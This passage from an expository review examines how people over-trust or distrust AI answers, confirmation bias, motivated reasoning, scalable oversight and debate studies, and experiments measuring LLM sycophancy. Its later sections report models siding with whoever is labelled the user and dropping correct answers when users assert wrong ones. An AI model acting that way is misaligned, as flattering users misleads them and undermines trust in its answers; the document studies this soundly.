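The replication, with 310 people, removed this problem. Anyone who asked the AI for advice saw one of three complete but wrong answers that the researchers had saved for that question, so failed requests and occasional correct replies could no longer affect the result. Declining fell from 44 per cent without AI to 3 per cent with it.

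Unlike the replication, the next experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence and paid for accuracy. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
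| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

People with AI were far more confident than people without it, but they were right far less often. Participants rated their confidence after every question, even those they declined to answer, so the ratings on declined questions could explain part of the confidence gap. But even if all of those ratings were zero, the unpaid group without AI would have averaged only about 36 on the questions they did answer.

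Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants, and got more answers right, but they did not reliably decline more often in this experiment. In the next experiment, when the researchers reminded people of the payments at every question, declining rose from 32 to 41 per cent without AI and from 2 to 8 per cent with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in search engines. Unpaid participants declined 35 per cent of the time without it and 1 per cent with it, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

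Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know it was wrong, so Collins's objection to the early anchoring experiments applies here too. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Someone who thought the AI was right three times in four should have answered every question and reported a confidence of about 75, which is close to what people did.

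Such trust was not unreasonable. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. A participant used to one of these models therefore had some reason to expect a correct answer. The experiments give clearer evidence of the money lost through misplaced trust than of the trust being irrational. Based on the figures in the table, paid participants with AI lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for those without it.

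The researchers also leave the role of fluency open. They suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond, but they also consider trust in AI and the possibility that having any answer at hand makes people see less downside in committing to one. Showing some people a wrong answer in polished prose and others the same answer as a single word could help separate these explanations.

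### Checking after reading the answer

Users who check an answer have usually read it first. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, tested how well people check answers they have already read. Scalable oversight is research into how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their larger study gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

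Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer by the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and adjusted their probabilities. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Finally, they researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a last estimate.

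Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the online research, even when the answer was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards correct ones over the whole process, so they were not simply accepting everything. But confidence in wrong answers also rose in a second wave of participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants finished with about 74 per cent accuracy, no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer unread.

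Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the answer, whether or not it supported the conclusion. The tenant might check whether the four cities in her chatbot's answer adopted rent control in the years it gave. The dates are right, so she trusts the answer more, although an answer with a false conclusion would probably have got them right too.

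Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 failed on questions for which the material online is misleading, and an unbiased researcher could have gone wrong on those too. Ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and their results could help settle this if they did better on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. They were right 73 per cent of the time overall, but individual scores ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, so a group this small can't settle much. Confirmation bias is a plausible cause of the rising confidence, but the study doesn't isolate it.

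Half of the 106 participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. The lists did not help. In the first wave, people who had them did slightly worse, with 72 per cent correct compared with 74 per cent for the others. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to guide a non-expert productively.

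### Arguments for both sides

A different remedy is to show people the case against an answer along with the case for it. Recchia and colleagues tried this in their other study, in which 192 people questioned a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban. The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before chatting with it.

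Reading both arguments made people follow the model less. With the average change in this group, a person who started at 50 per cent confidence in the model's answer would end at about 74 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the group that only chatted. Final accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without them, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how much the two groups improved. Neither group was more accurate than the model, which was right 75 per cent of the time.

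Reading the arguments for both sides did help people answer correctly more often when the model's direct answer was wrong. This result is promising but tentative, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

Each participant faced one question on which the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 still chose the correct option. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot had supported the correct option during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. The researchers point out that catching contradictions would be much less useful against a model that is wrong but consistent.

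Extra doubt also makes judgements less accurate when the model is usually right. People who had read both arguments had a worse average Brier score (0.376) than those who had only chatted with the model (0.329). The Brier score penalises probabilities by the square of their distance from the truth, so lower is better. The group that only chatted was more willing to trust the model, which helped them on three questions out of four. With a less reliable model, the group that read both arguments could have scored better.

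There seems to be no published replication of either study with newer models. Current models would probably answer more of these questions correctly, so accepting their answers would work better on average. Their remaining mistakes might be harder for a non-expert to find.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests the same idea with claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims after either a debate between two AI systems or a conversation with one AI adviser that argued for a single side. Debate led to better accuracy overall, while the single adviser tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right. Among people with sceptical views on COVID-19, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent with the adviser. The final gap of 4.7 points was not statistically significant, and more than half of it was there at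 the start.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper from October 2026, is more positive about human judges. It also used AI judges instructed to hold a particular prior belief about the topic.

An assistant can also present evidence without giving a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people rated whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, with varying help from an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it added its own verdict and a confidence score, but not when it showed them only search results and selected evidence. The tenant could ask the chatbot for the main studies on each side and read what they found before asking which side is right.

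## Motivated reasoning about welcome and unwelcome answers

Suppose the tenant does ask the chatbot for the main studies on each side. It describes one study that found lower rents after a city introduced controls and another that found higher rents, and she thinks the first study is better. She may think so because she wants rent control to work, or because she already believed that it lowers rents. A person with the same prior belief and no interest in the vote would also have preferred the first study, because the second would have seemed more likely to be mistaken.

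### When distrust is reasonable

Take a user who gives a claim a probability of 0.8. She thinks that an AI is right 70 per cent of the time on questions like this, whether the claim is true or false. She asks it whether the claim is true. Before she reads the answer, she should expect these outcomes:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | AI agrees with her: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | AI disagrees: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
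| Claim is false | AI disagrees: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | AI agrees with her: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |

The AI will agree with her with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If it agrees, it is right with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. It will disagree with probability 0.38, in which case it is right with probability 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37.

So under Bayes' rule, she should trust the same AI at 90 per cent or 37 per cent depending on what it says, and the calculation doesn't include her wishes. A researcher who saw only her ratings would find a gap of 53 percentage points between congruent and incongruent answers, and might well call it motivated reasoning.

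She still learns from the incongruent answer. It lowers her belief in the claim from 0.80 to 0.63, while a congruent answer would have raised it to 0.90. The answer she thinks is probably wrong therefore changes her belief more (by 17 points) than the one she thinks is probably right (10 points). This matters when interpreting experiments, because some measure how people rate an answer and others measure how far it changes their minds.

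Disagreement can also be a good reason to trust the AI less in future. Suppose she thinks this chatbot is equally likely to be a good one that is right 90 per cent of the time or a poor one that is right 50 per cent of the time. After one answer that contradicts her view, the probability that the chatbot is the good one falls to 34 per cent, and she should expect it to be right on 64 per cent of similar questions instead of 70. After an answer that agrees with her view, she should expect 74 per cent. Someone who is wrong about many things can therefore come to distrust an accurate chatbot without any error in reasoning.

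To find a bias, a researcher has to show that a user's verdict goes beyond what her prior belief and her trust in the AI justify. Suppose she rates a congruent answer at 0.90 and an incongruent one at 0.25. Given her prior belief, the first rating makes sense if she thinks the AI is right about 70 per cent of the time, but the second makes sense only if she thinks it is right 57 per cent of the time. No single level of trust explains both ratings, so she seems to have judged the two answers by different standards.

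Even this wouldn't prove a motive, since confirmation bias can occur without one. The test can also miss a motive. Perhaps the tenant is so sure about rent control only because she has spent years remembering convenient examples. She could then judge every answer soundly given that belief, and a study of her reactions would find nothing wrong.

### The objection to two common experiments

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, raise this problem for two standard experiments in political psychology. In the design they call Outcome Switching, everyone reads the same description of a study's methods, but the study's conclusion is politically welcome to some readers and unwelcome to others. In Party Cues, everyone reads the same information, but a source on either the reader's own side or the other side endorses it.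 If people judge the same material differently, researchers often conclude that political motivation affected their reasoning.

Because readers are randomly assigned a version, such an experiment can show that switching the conclusion changed their verdicts. But to attribute the change to motivation, researchers must also assume that the switch affected verdicts only by making the conclusion more or less welcome. Statisticians call this the excludability assumption, and Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often violate it. For example, if half of a group of hopeful tenants read that rents fell and the other half read that rents rose, the second conclusion is both less welcome and less plausible to them. Endorsements have a similar problem because people may think their own party is right more often.

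A surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a study's methods, so readers don't always have to judge the methods the same way whatever the study found. If a bathroom scale shows that a cat weighs 40 kilograms, the owner should conclude that the scale is broken, even if it looked fine before.

Despite this objection, people in these experiments may well have favoured conclusions they liked. An experiment of this kind would record that effect together with the effect of their prior beliefs. Kim (2025), in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, cites Tappin and colleagues, among others, for the view that earlier work as a whole doesn't justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable.

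### A test in which both messages are equally plausible

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment to get round the problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked people factual questions with numerical answers and had them state their median, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true answer was above their median, or that it was below, and judged whether the message's source was truthful.

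Suppose the tenant asks how far rents fell in cities with controls, compared with similar cities without them, and her median estimate is 3 per cent. A source that either always tells the truth or always lies tells her that the fall was larger. If the source is truthful, the probability of this message is 0.5, the chance she gives to a larger fall. If the source lies, the probability is also 0.5, the chance she gives to a smaller fall. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the message gives her no evidence about whether the source is truthful, and neither would a message that the fall was smaller. If she trusts the source more when it reports a larger fall, her prior belief can't be the reason, but the fact that a larger fall is better news for her can explain it.

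In *The Fake News Effect*, a 2020 working paper, people judged messages that favoured their political party about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. The published version reports evidence of politically motivated reasoning on seven topics, including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

Nine points is a real bias if the answers should have been identical, but it is much smaller than the 53 points that prior belief alone produces for the user in the worked example. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different settings, one of them invented. Still, it suggests that when people rate welcome answers far above unwelcome ones, most of the gap could come from reasonable disbelief and only some of it from motivated reasoning.

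The test works only if people state their true medians. Suppose the tenant says 3 per cent but really thinks there is a 54.5 per cent chance that the fall was larger. If she also thinks the source is as likely to lie as to tell the truth, Bayes' rule leads her to rate the two messages as 54.5 and 45.5 per cent likely to be true, a 9-point gap that involves no motivated reasoning. Careless mistakes in both directions would mostly cancel out over many people, but a systematic error would not, for instance if partisans made their guesses more moderate than their beliefs to seem reasonable.

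Replacing Thaler's source with a real chatbot would add another difficulty, because users may think that chatbots err more often in one direction. If the tenant believes chatbots usually understate the benefits of rent control, she has a reason to doubt "smaller than 3 per cent" regardless of what she hopes. The AI experiments closest to this question use simpler comparisons, in which the welcome answer is usually also the more plausible one.

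### Answers that contradict a prior belief

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) tested whether citations help people trust an answer they disagree with. The researchers set up versions of GPT-4o to answer as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican would, with three citations or none. Participants saw screenshots of one answer from each of the six versions, on divisive subjects such as abortion and immigration, and rated their trust in the chatbot on seven-point scales. The analysis covered the 66 participants who described themselves as liberal or conservative.

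In a study of 66 people, participants trusted a chatbot's performance about 0.55 points more when its answer matched their politics than when it opposed them. The difference for moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and benevolence, was 0.97 points. Citations had no detectable effect on either kind of trust, whether or not the answer matched participants' politics. However, a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect, and some participants may also have distrusted the cited sources.

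These results don't show that users' reasoning was motivated. Someone who thinks stricter gun laws save lives has reason to rate a chatbot lower if it argues against such laws, just as the user who wasn't sure how good her chatbot was had reason to trust it less after an incongruent answer. Questions such as "Should gun laws be stricter?" also depend partly on values, and a person who thinks abortion is wrong may reasonably conclude from a chatbot's defence of it that the chatbot's values differ from hers.

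Participants trusted moderate answers about as much as answers that agreed with them. Moderate answers scored 0.56 points higher for performance and 0.85 higher for morality than answers that opposed the participant. If people had been rewarding the chatbot for pleasing them, we would expect the answers that agreed with them to earn more trust than the moderate ones. But a moderate answer may not threaten anyone's beliefs, and it may also have been better than an answer written in the role of a partisan.

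Participants in a larger study, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), had less reason to care what the answer was. The 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional person asked for advice from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, depending on the group. Some participants read intuitive advice, such as eating less saturated fat to lower cholesterol or going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that the researchers considered accurate but counterintuitive, such as eating fewer carbohydrates while allowing full-fat dairy, or treating acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

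On a five-point scale, people rated the credibility of the intuitive advice at 3.46 on average and the counterintuitive advice at 3.12. The gap did not differ reliably between the nurse and the two AI advisers. It was wider for chest pain (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20 points). The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high.

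This looks like an effect of prior belief, since participants had no obvious reason to hope that a fictional patient should avoid butter. Prior belief could also explain the wider gap for chest pain, if people are surer about chest pain than about dairy. In the worked example, raising the user's prior belief from 0.8 to 0.95 widens the gap between congruent and incongruent answers from 53 to 87 points. Participants were also less willing to say that the patient should follow counterintuitive advice about chest pain, but that is sensible when a mistake could be fatal.

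Neither study measured what each person believed about the particular question before showing the answer. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, did this with 81 people, who each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each patient, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation from an AI voice and decided again. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. Four agreed with the participant's first choice and four contradicted it.

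Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed. Their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 after the AI agreed, but fell only from 4.42 to 4.34 after it contradicted them. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

The researchers accept that automation bias alone could explain the changed diagnoses. They argue that the confidence ratings also show confirmation bias, because someone equally sensitive to agreeing and contradicting recommendations would lose about as much confidence when contradicted as she gained when the recommendation agreed with her.

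That expectation doesn't hold for people who switch. Suppose a participant gives her own diagnosis a probability of 0.5 and each of the two others 0.25. She thinks the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and that its errors fall equally on the wrong options. If it agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 0.82. If it names another diagnosis, the probability of her own should fall to 0.26 and that of the AI's should rise to 0.61, so she should switch and end up more confident than she began. Similarly, when the AI contradicted people in the experiment, their confidence rose by 0.24 points in the 148 cases where they switched and fell by 0.36 points in the 176 cases where they kept their diagnosis, so the average change was small.

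The people who kept their diagnosis are better evidence for the researchers' view, because their confidence refers to the same diagnosis throughout. They lost much less confidence when the AI contradicted them than people gained when it agreed, and the difference remained when the researchers left out everyone who switched. But the people who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it probably include many who found the AI unconvincing and so had little reason to lose confidence. When the AI agreed, almost everyone kept their diagnosis, including those who trusted the AI a good deal. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but a difference in trust between the two groups could also contribute.

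The experiment can't show a motive in either case, because participants judged invented patients. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues point out that people might hold more firmly to a hoped-for or feared diagnosis if the symptoms were their own, or might rely on the AI less because they know their own bodies. A man who hopes that his chest pain is indigestion, for example, might welcome an AI's agreement.

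### Answers with a political slant

The health-advice study also included a more obviously political question, in which a woman asks whether she should freeze her eggs so that she can have children later. Landrum and colleagues wrote a neutral reply, a conservative-leaning one that stressed starting a family and conceiving naturally, and a liberal-leaning one that stressed the woman's autonomy. If political loyalty affected people's judgement, Republican voters should have liked the conservative reply more, relative to the others, than Democratic voters did.

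Participants gave the conservative reply an average credibility of 3.06, against 3.42 for the neutral reply and 3.34 for the liberal one. This pattern did not vary detectably with how they had voted (P = .98), so the result shows neither a political motive nor an effect of different political beliefs. Participants may have thought the conservative reply was less helpful to a woman who wanted to know about freezing her eggs.

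But this is a weak test, because the slant was hard to notice and people can hardly defend their side against a slant they haven't seen. On a scale from 1 (strong conservative bias) to 5 (strong liberal bias), the average ratings of the three replies ranged from 2.80 to 3.12, and the median rating for each was no political bias.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) made the politics much more explicit. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that orthodox academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) in three rounds. The researchers told the model what the participant believed and instructed it to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. Sycophancy could therefore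 have produced a welcome answer only if the model ignored its instructions.

Before the chat, participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The control group saw no information about bias. Another group read a general caution that AI can be biased and isn't a definitive source of truth. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these two groups also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Republicans in this group read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inaugural fund.

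Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, 0.93 points after the shorter warning and 0.86 points after the stronger warning, which mentioned Altman. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 16 to 40 per cent). In the control group, 34.4 per cent of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1 per cent after the stronger warning. The general caution that AI can be biased made almost no difference, so such a reminder alone doesn't explain the reduced persuasion.

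The warnings work much like the party cues that Tappin and colleagues criticise. They may make people want to resist a hostile source, but they also give people a reason to think the source is less reliable. Suppose the user in the worked example holds the mistaken belief with a probability of 0.8. If she thinks the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, its disagreement should bring her down to 0.63. If the warning lowers her estimate of its accuracy to 65 per cent, she should come down only to 0.68, which makes the AI about 30 per cent less persuasive. Agreement on a five-point scale isn't the same as a probability, but a small loss of trust could produce an effect of the observed size without any irrationality.

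DiGiuseppe and Robison also looked at what people wrote to ChatGPT. They had another model compare pairs of conversations and judge which person was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they were more dismissive. The researchers think this fits motivated reasoning best, since people who had dismissed the source would have had little reason to argue with it.

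That is fair evidence against lazy dismissal but weaker evidence of a motive, because someone who suspects that a source is slanted has good reason to question it closely. To distinguish motivated reasoning from reasonable suspicion, one could check whether people dropped their objections when the model answered them well. Good answers should make people easier to persuade if they were asking in good faith, but those defending their party might just look for another objection.

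If party loyalty caused the resistance, one might expect the warning to most affect strong partisans and people who are very hostile to the other party. The researchers found no significant difference for either group, but such comparisons need very large samples, and the experiment was designed to detect the overall effect.

The best hint of a motive may come from people whose mistaken belief didn't fit their party. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left, then see it argue against rent control. If he took the warning literally, he should find the argument more convincing than he would have without it, because the argument goes against ChatGPT's supposed bias. Yet the researchers report that the warning made ChatGPT less persuasive whether or not the belief fitted the person's party. So people seem to have treated the warning as a general reason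 to distrust ChatGPT, without considering which way the supposed bias would push its answer. Hostility to the other party could explain this, but so could a belief that biased sources are careless whichever side they argue for.

### People who accept unwelcome answers

Even after the stronger warning, people moved 0.86 points against their own view. The control group moved 1.20 points, about 30 per cent of the scale. Much of that movement came from the 34.4 per cent who gave up the belief completely. Everyone had started with an agreement of at least 2, and these people ended at 0, so they account for at least 0.69 of the 1.20 points. The others moved by less than 0.8 points on average.

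The chats may not have caused all of this movement. The experiment had no group that answered the same question twice without talking to ChatGPT. The researchers had chosen people who at least moderately agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them had probably agreed on a whim and would have given a lower answer the second time anyway. Others may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for. If 0.20 points of the change in each group had nothing to do with the chat, ChatGPT's own effect was 1.00 points in the control group and 0.66 after the stronger warning. The warning would then have reduced persuasion by 34 per cent instead of 28. The results therefore probably somewhat overstate how persuasive ChatGPT was and somewhat understate how well the warning worked.

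Language models can also move people away from the truth. *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which DiGiuseppe and Robison cite, reports experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model. Their belief rose when the researchers had told the model to argue for the theory and fell when they had told it to argue against it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept only what they already believe. But the participants were unsure about the theory they discussed, so they had less to defend than the tenant has.

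None of this contradicts Kunda's theory, since a model that answers each objection with new evidence makes it harder to find reasons for a welcome conclusion. The results do count against the stronger view that partisans are almost impossible to persuade. They can't rule out a smaller bias, because people may change their views a lot but still less than they should. The user in the worked example should move 17 points after an incongruent answer. If motivated reasoning limited her to 12, she would still move more than the 10 points warranted by a congruent answer, and an experiment that measured only the change would not detect her bias.

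People in these experiments also had less control over what they read than they would have at home. DiGiuseppe and Robison paid their participants to argue for three rounds with a model that opposed them, whereas the tenant can close the window after the first unwelcome sentence or ask a question unlikely to produce one. Participants who had read the stronger warning said afterwards that they were less willing to use AI to challenge their views again.

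## How questions and stated opinions change the model's answer

Outside an experiment, the tenant chooses what to ask. A question such as "Why does rent control lower rents?" invites a list of reasons, whoever asks it. If she says she supports rent control before asking whether it works, the chatbot may favour her opinion. If she mentions that she expects rents to fall by 4 per cent, the chatbot's forecast may be closer to 4, perhaps even if it gives her opinion no weight.

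She could get a congruent answer in each case, but the remedies differ.

### Narrow questions

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined one-sided questions in 21 studies with 9,906 people. They call a search term narrow if it leans towards one side, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health benefits and risks".

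In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on subjects such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote search terms to learn more about them. Between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms were narrow, depending on the topic. The terms leaned weakly towards the writer's beliefs, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. In another study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8 per cent said they had written their search term to confirm what they believed. If people report their motives accurately, this confirmation bias mostly occurs without a desire to confirm a belief.

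The researchers randomly assigned narrow search terms to test how they affect beliefs. On all six topics, people who searched Google for opposite terms ended up with different beliefs, and each group leaned in the direction of its term. In a similar experiment, 52 per cent of students who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for its risks.

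The researchers repeated the test with ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, which is an old model now. They showed each of 774 people an answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Beliefs again differed in the direction of the query. The gap between the two groups was about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, crime rates and gas prices, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view.

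Each person read a randomly assigned answer, so their prior beliefs can't explain the gap. But sycophancy could explain part of it, because the model may have treated the statement "Nuclear energy is good" as the user's opinion. The queries about crime and gas prices were also statements. A cleaner test would have used questions that lean one way without asserting anything.

Narrow searching also seems to explain only a small part of why people keep their beliefs. In a caffeine study of 751 people, half used their own search term and half used a broad one. Among those who used their own, each extra point on the belief scale before the search was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards, and the direction of the search term accounted for only about 0.045 of that. Among those who used the broad term, each extra point was associated with 0.55 extra points afterwards. People often have other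 reasons, including good ones, to keep a belief.

Leung and Urminsky then tried to get users to correct for their own narrow searches. A second search didn't measurably help. People's final beliefs were at least as closely tied to their initial ones after two searches as after one, though 130 participants may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. In another experiment, they asked some people to consider, before searching, how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. The rest of the gap may have remained because people can't easily imagine evidence they haven't read.

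Changing the chatbot's answers shifted users' beliefs without any effort on their part. In the last study, 793 people asked a chatbot their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and another to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who received the balanced answers had beliefs about ageing minds that were 0.58 points more positive than the other group's, and they found the answers about as useful and relevant.

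The study measured beliefs, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the balanced answers brought people closer to the truth. Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results can expose some users to more misinformation, and that people with strong views may not change their minds. But the study suggests that a chatbot can give a broader answer than the user asked for without annoying them.

### The same question with and without an opinion

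Researchers can measure the effect of a stated opinion without human participants. They send a model the same question in separate conversations, once with no opinion (the hidden-view condition), once with an opinion, and once with the opposite opinion.

Suppose a model says that rent control lowers city-wide rents in 60 of 100 runs when the user states no view (the hidden-view condition), in 80 when she says she believes this, and in 50 when she says she doubts it. Stating belief raises the rate by 20 points and stating doubt lowers it by 10, which makes a 30-point gap between believers and doubters. Without the hidden-view condition, a researcher could measure the gap but not the two separate shifts.

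Leaving out the opposite opinion could be more misleading. If the model also said yes in 80 runs when the user doubted the claim, it would be saying yes more often whenever the user began with a remark about rent control, whatever opinion the remark expressed.

The wording of the question can also lean towards one side, so it should stay fixed or vary independently of the user's stated opinion. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently and tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano. In one prompt, a user says she believes that abortion is totally justified and then asks whether it is. In another, she states the same belief but asks whether abortion is totally unjustified. The researchers also reversed the belief. Over the full set of prompts, a model that ignored the user's belief would agree with her half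 the time, and so would a model that always said yes.

Asking for one side of the argument affected these models' answers much more than stating an opinion alone. Across ten topics, the answers matched the user's stated belief between 43 and 57 per cent of the time, so the belief alone had little effect. When prompts told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the user's view, the answers went in the requested direction between 63 and 84 per cent of the time.

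However, the comparison with 50 per cent works only if every answer takes a side. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the user in 50.3 per cent of its answers, disagreed in 42.1 per cent and took no side in the rest, so it agreed more often than it disagreed, even though 50.3 per cent looks like no effect. The models also had to answer yes or no with a brief explanation, and the analysis counted only the verdicts. It would have missed a model that kept the same verdict but left out the facts the user disliked.

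### Swapping the two sides of a dispute

In a dispute between two people, a researcher can reverse the user's position without changing the facts. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes about matters such as shared flats, loans and inheritances. Each prompt gave both people's accounts in full, labelled one as "my" side and the other as "their" side, and asked which side the model would take. The researchers presented each dispute with both labellings and in both orders, which made 240 prompts.

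They measured how the swap changed the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model sides with a given person. Making that person the user raised the log-odds by an average of 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise be undecided between a tenant and her flatmate, a change of 9.34 means that it would side with the tenant about 99 per cent of the time if she was the one asking, and about 1 per cent of the time if the flatmate was. In a minority of the disputes, however, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

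This is strong evidence of sycophancy because the word "my" gives the model almost no information about who is right. People who seek an outside opinion may be slightly more reasonable than people who don't, but that could hardly justify so large a change. The results may not apply to newer models, and because answers were limited to one word, the model couldn't say that both people had a point.

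Christian and Mazor also created a hidden-view condition by replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This gave them a baseline for checking whether a remedy made a model fair or biased it towards the other person. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected, favouring the other person by an average of 5.94, while Qwen2.5-7B still strongly favoured the user.

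Showing the model the verdict of a copy of itself that hadn't been told which person was the user worked better. GPT-4.1 followed this verdict 79 per cent of the time, and more often when it favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it didn't (76 per cent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". A simpler explanation is that the model gave the copy's verdict a lot of weight but kept some of its bias towards the user.

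### How the user phrases a claim

Most factual questions have a correct answer, so researchers can check whether the user's opinion made the model's answer better or worse. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on about 42,000 short factual questions. They asked each question on its own, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways.

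The researchers separated the questions a model had answered correctly on its own from those it had got wrong. These are the average rates of change over the models and nine topics:

| | Right alone, then wrong | Wrong alone, then right |
|---|---|---|
| User states the correct answer | 4.5% | 52.8% |
| User states a wrong answer | 19.5% | 9.6% |

Seo and colleagues call the 19.5 per cent the sycophancy rate and the 52.8 per cent the correction rate. The sycophancy rate includes every change from a right answer to a wrong one, even if the new answer isn't the user's. Some of these changes may come from the extra text in the prompt, because models also abandoned 4.5 per cent of their correct answers when the user agreed with them.

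Users' opinions make a model more accurate only if the users are right often enough. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly on its own and changes its answers at the average rates would gain about 16 correct answers and lose 3 if the user always stated the correct answer. It would lose about 14 and gain 3 if the user always stated a wrong one. Its accuracy therefore improves if the user is right more than about 46 per cent of the time, assuming that the user is no more likely to be right on the questions the model answers correctly on its own.

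The phrasing with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28 per cent. But a model that replies "X" is arguably answering the question as asked, because the user has just said what "we" think. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the phrasing may change the task. The phrasing with the next largest effect attributed the wrong answer to an unnamed expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points.

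The user's certainty also affected the models' answers. "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive phrasing, whether the opinion was right or wrong. Some sensitivity to certainty is sensible, because people who say they are sure are probably right more often. It is harder to explain why an expert's opinion had a large effect when the user reported it, while the user's own claim to be an expert made little difference.

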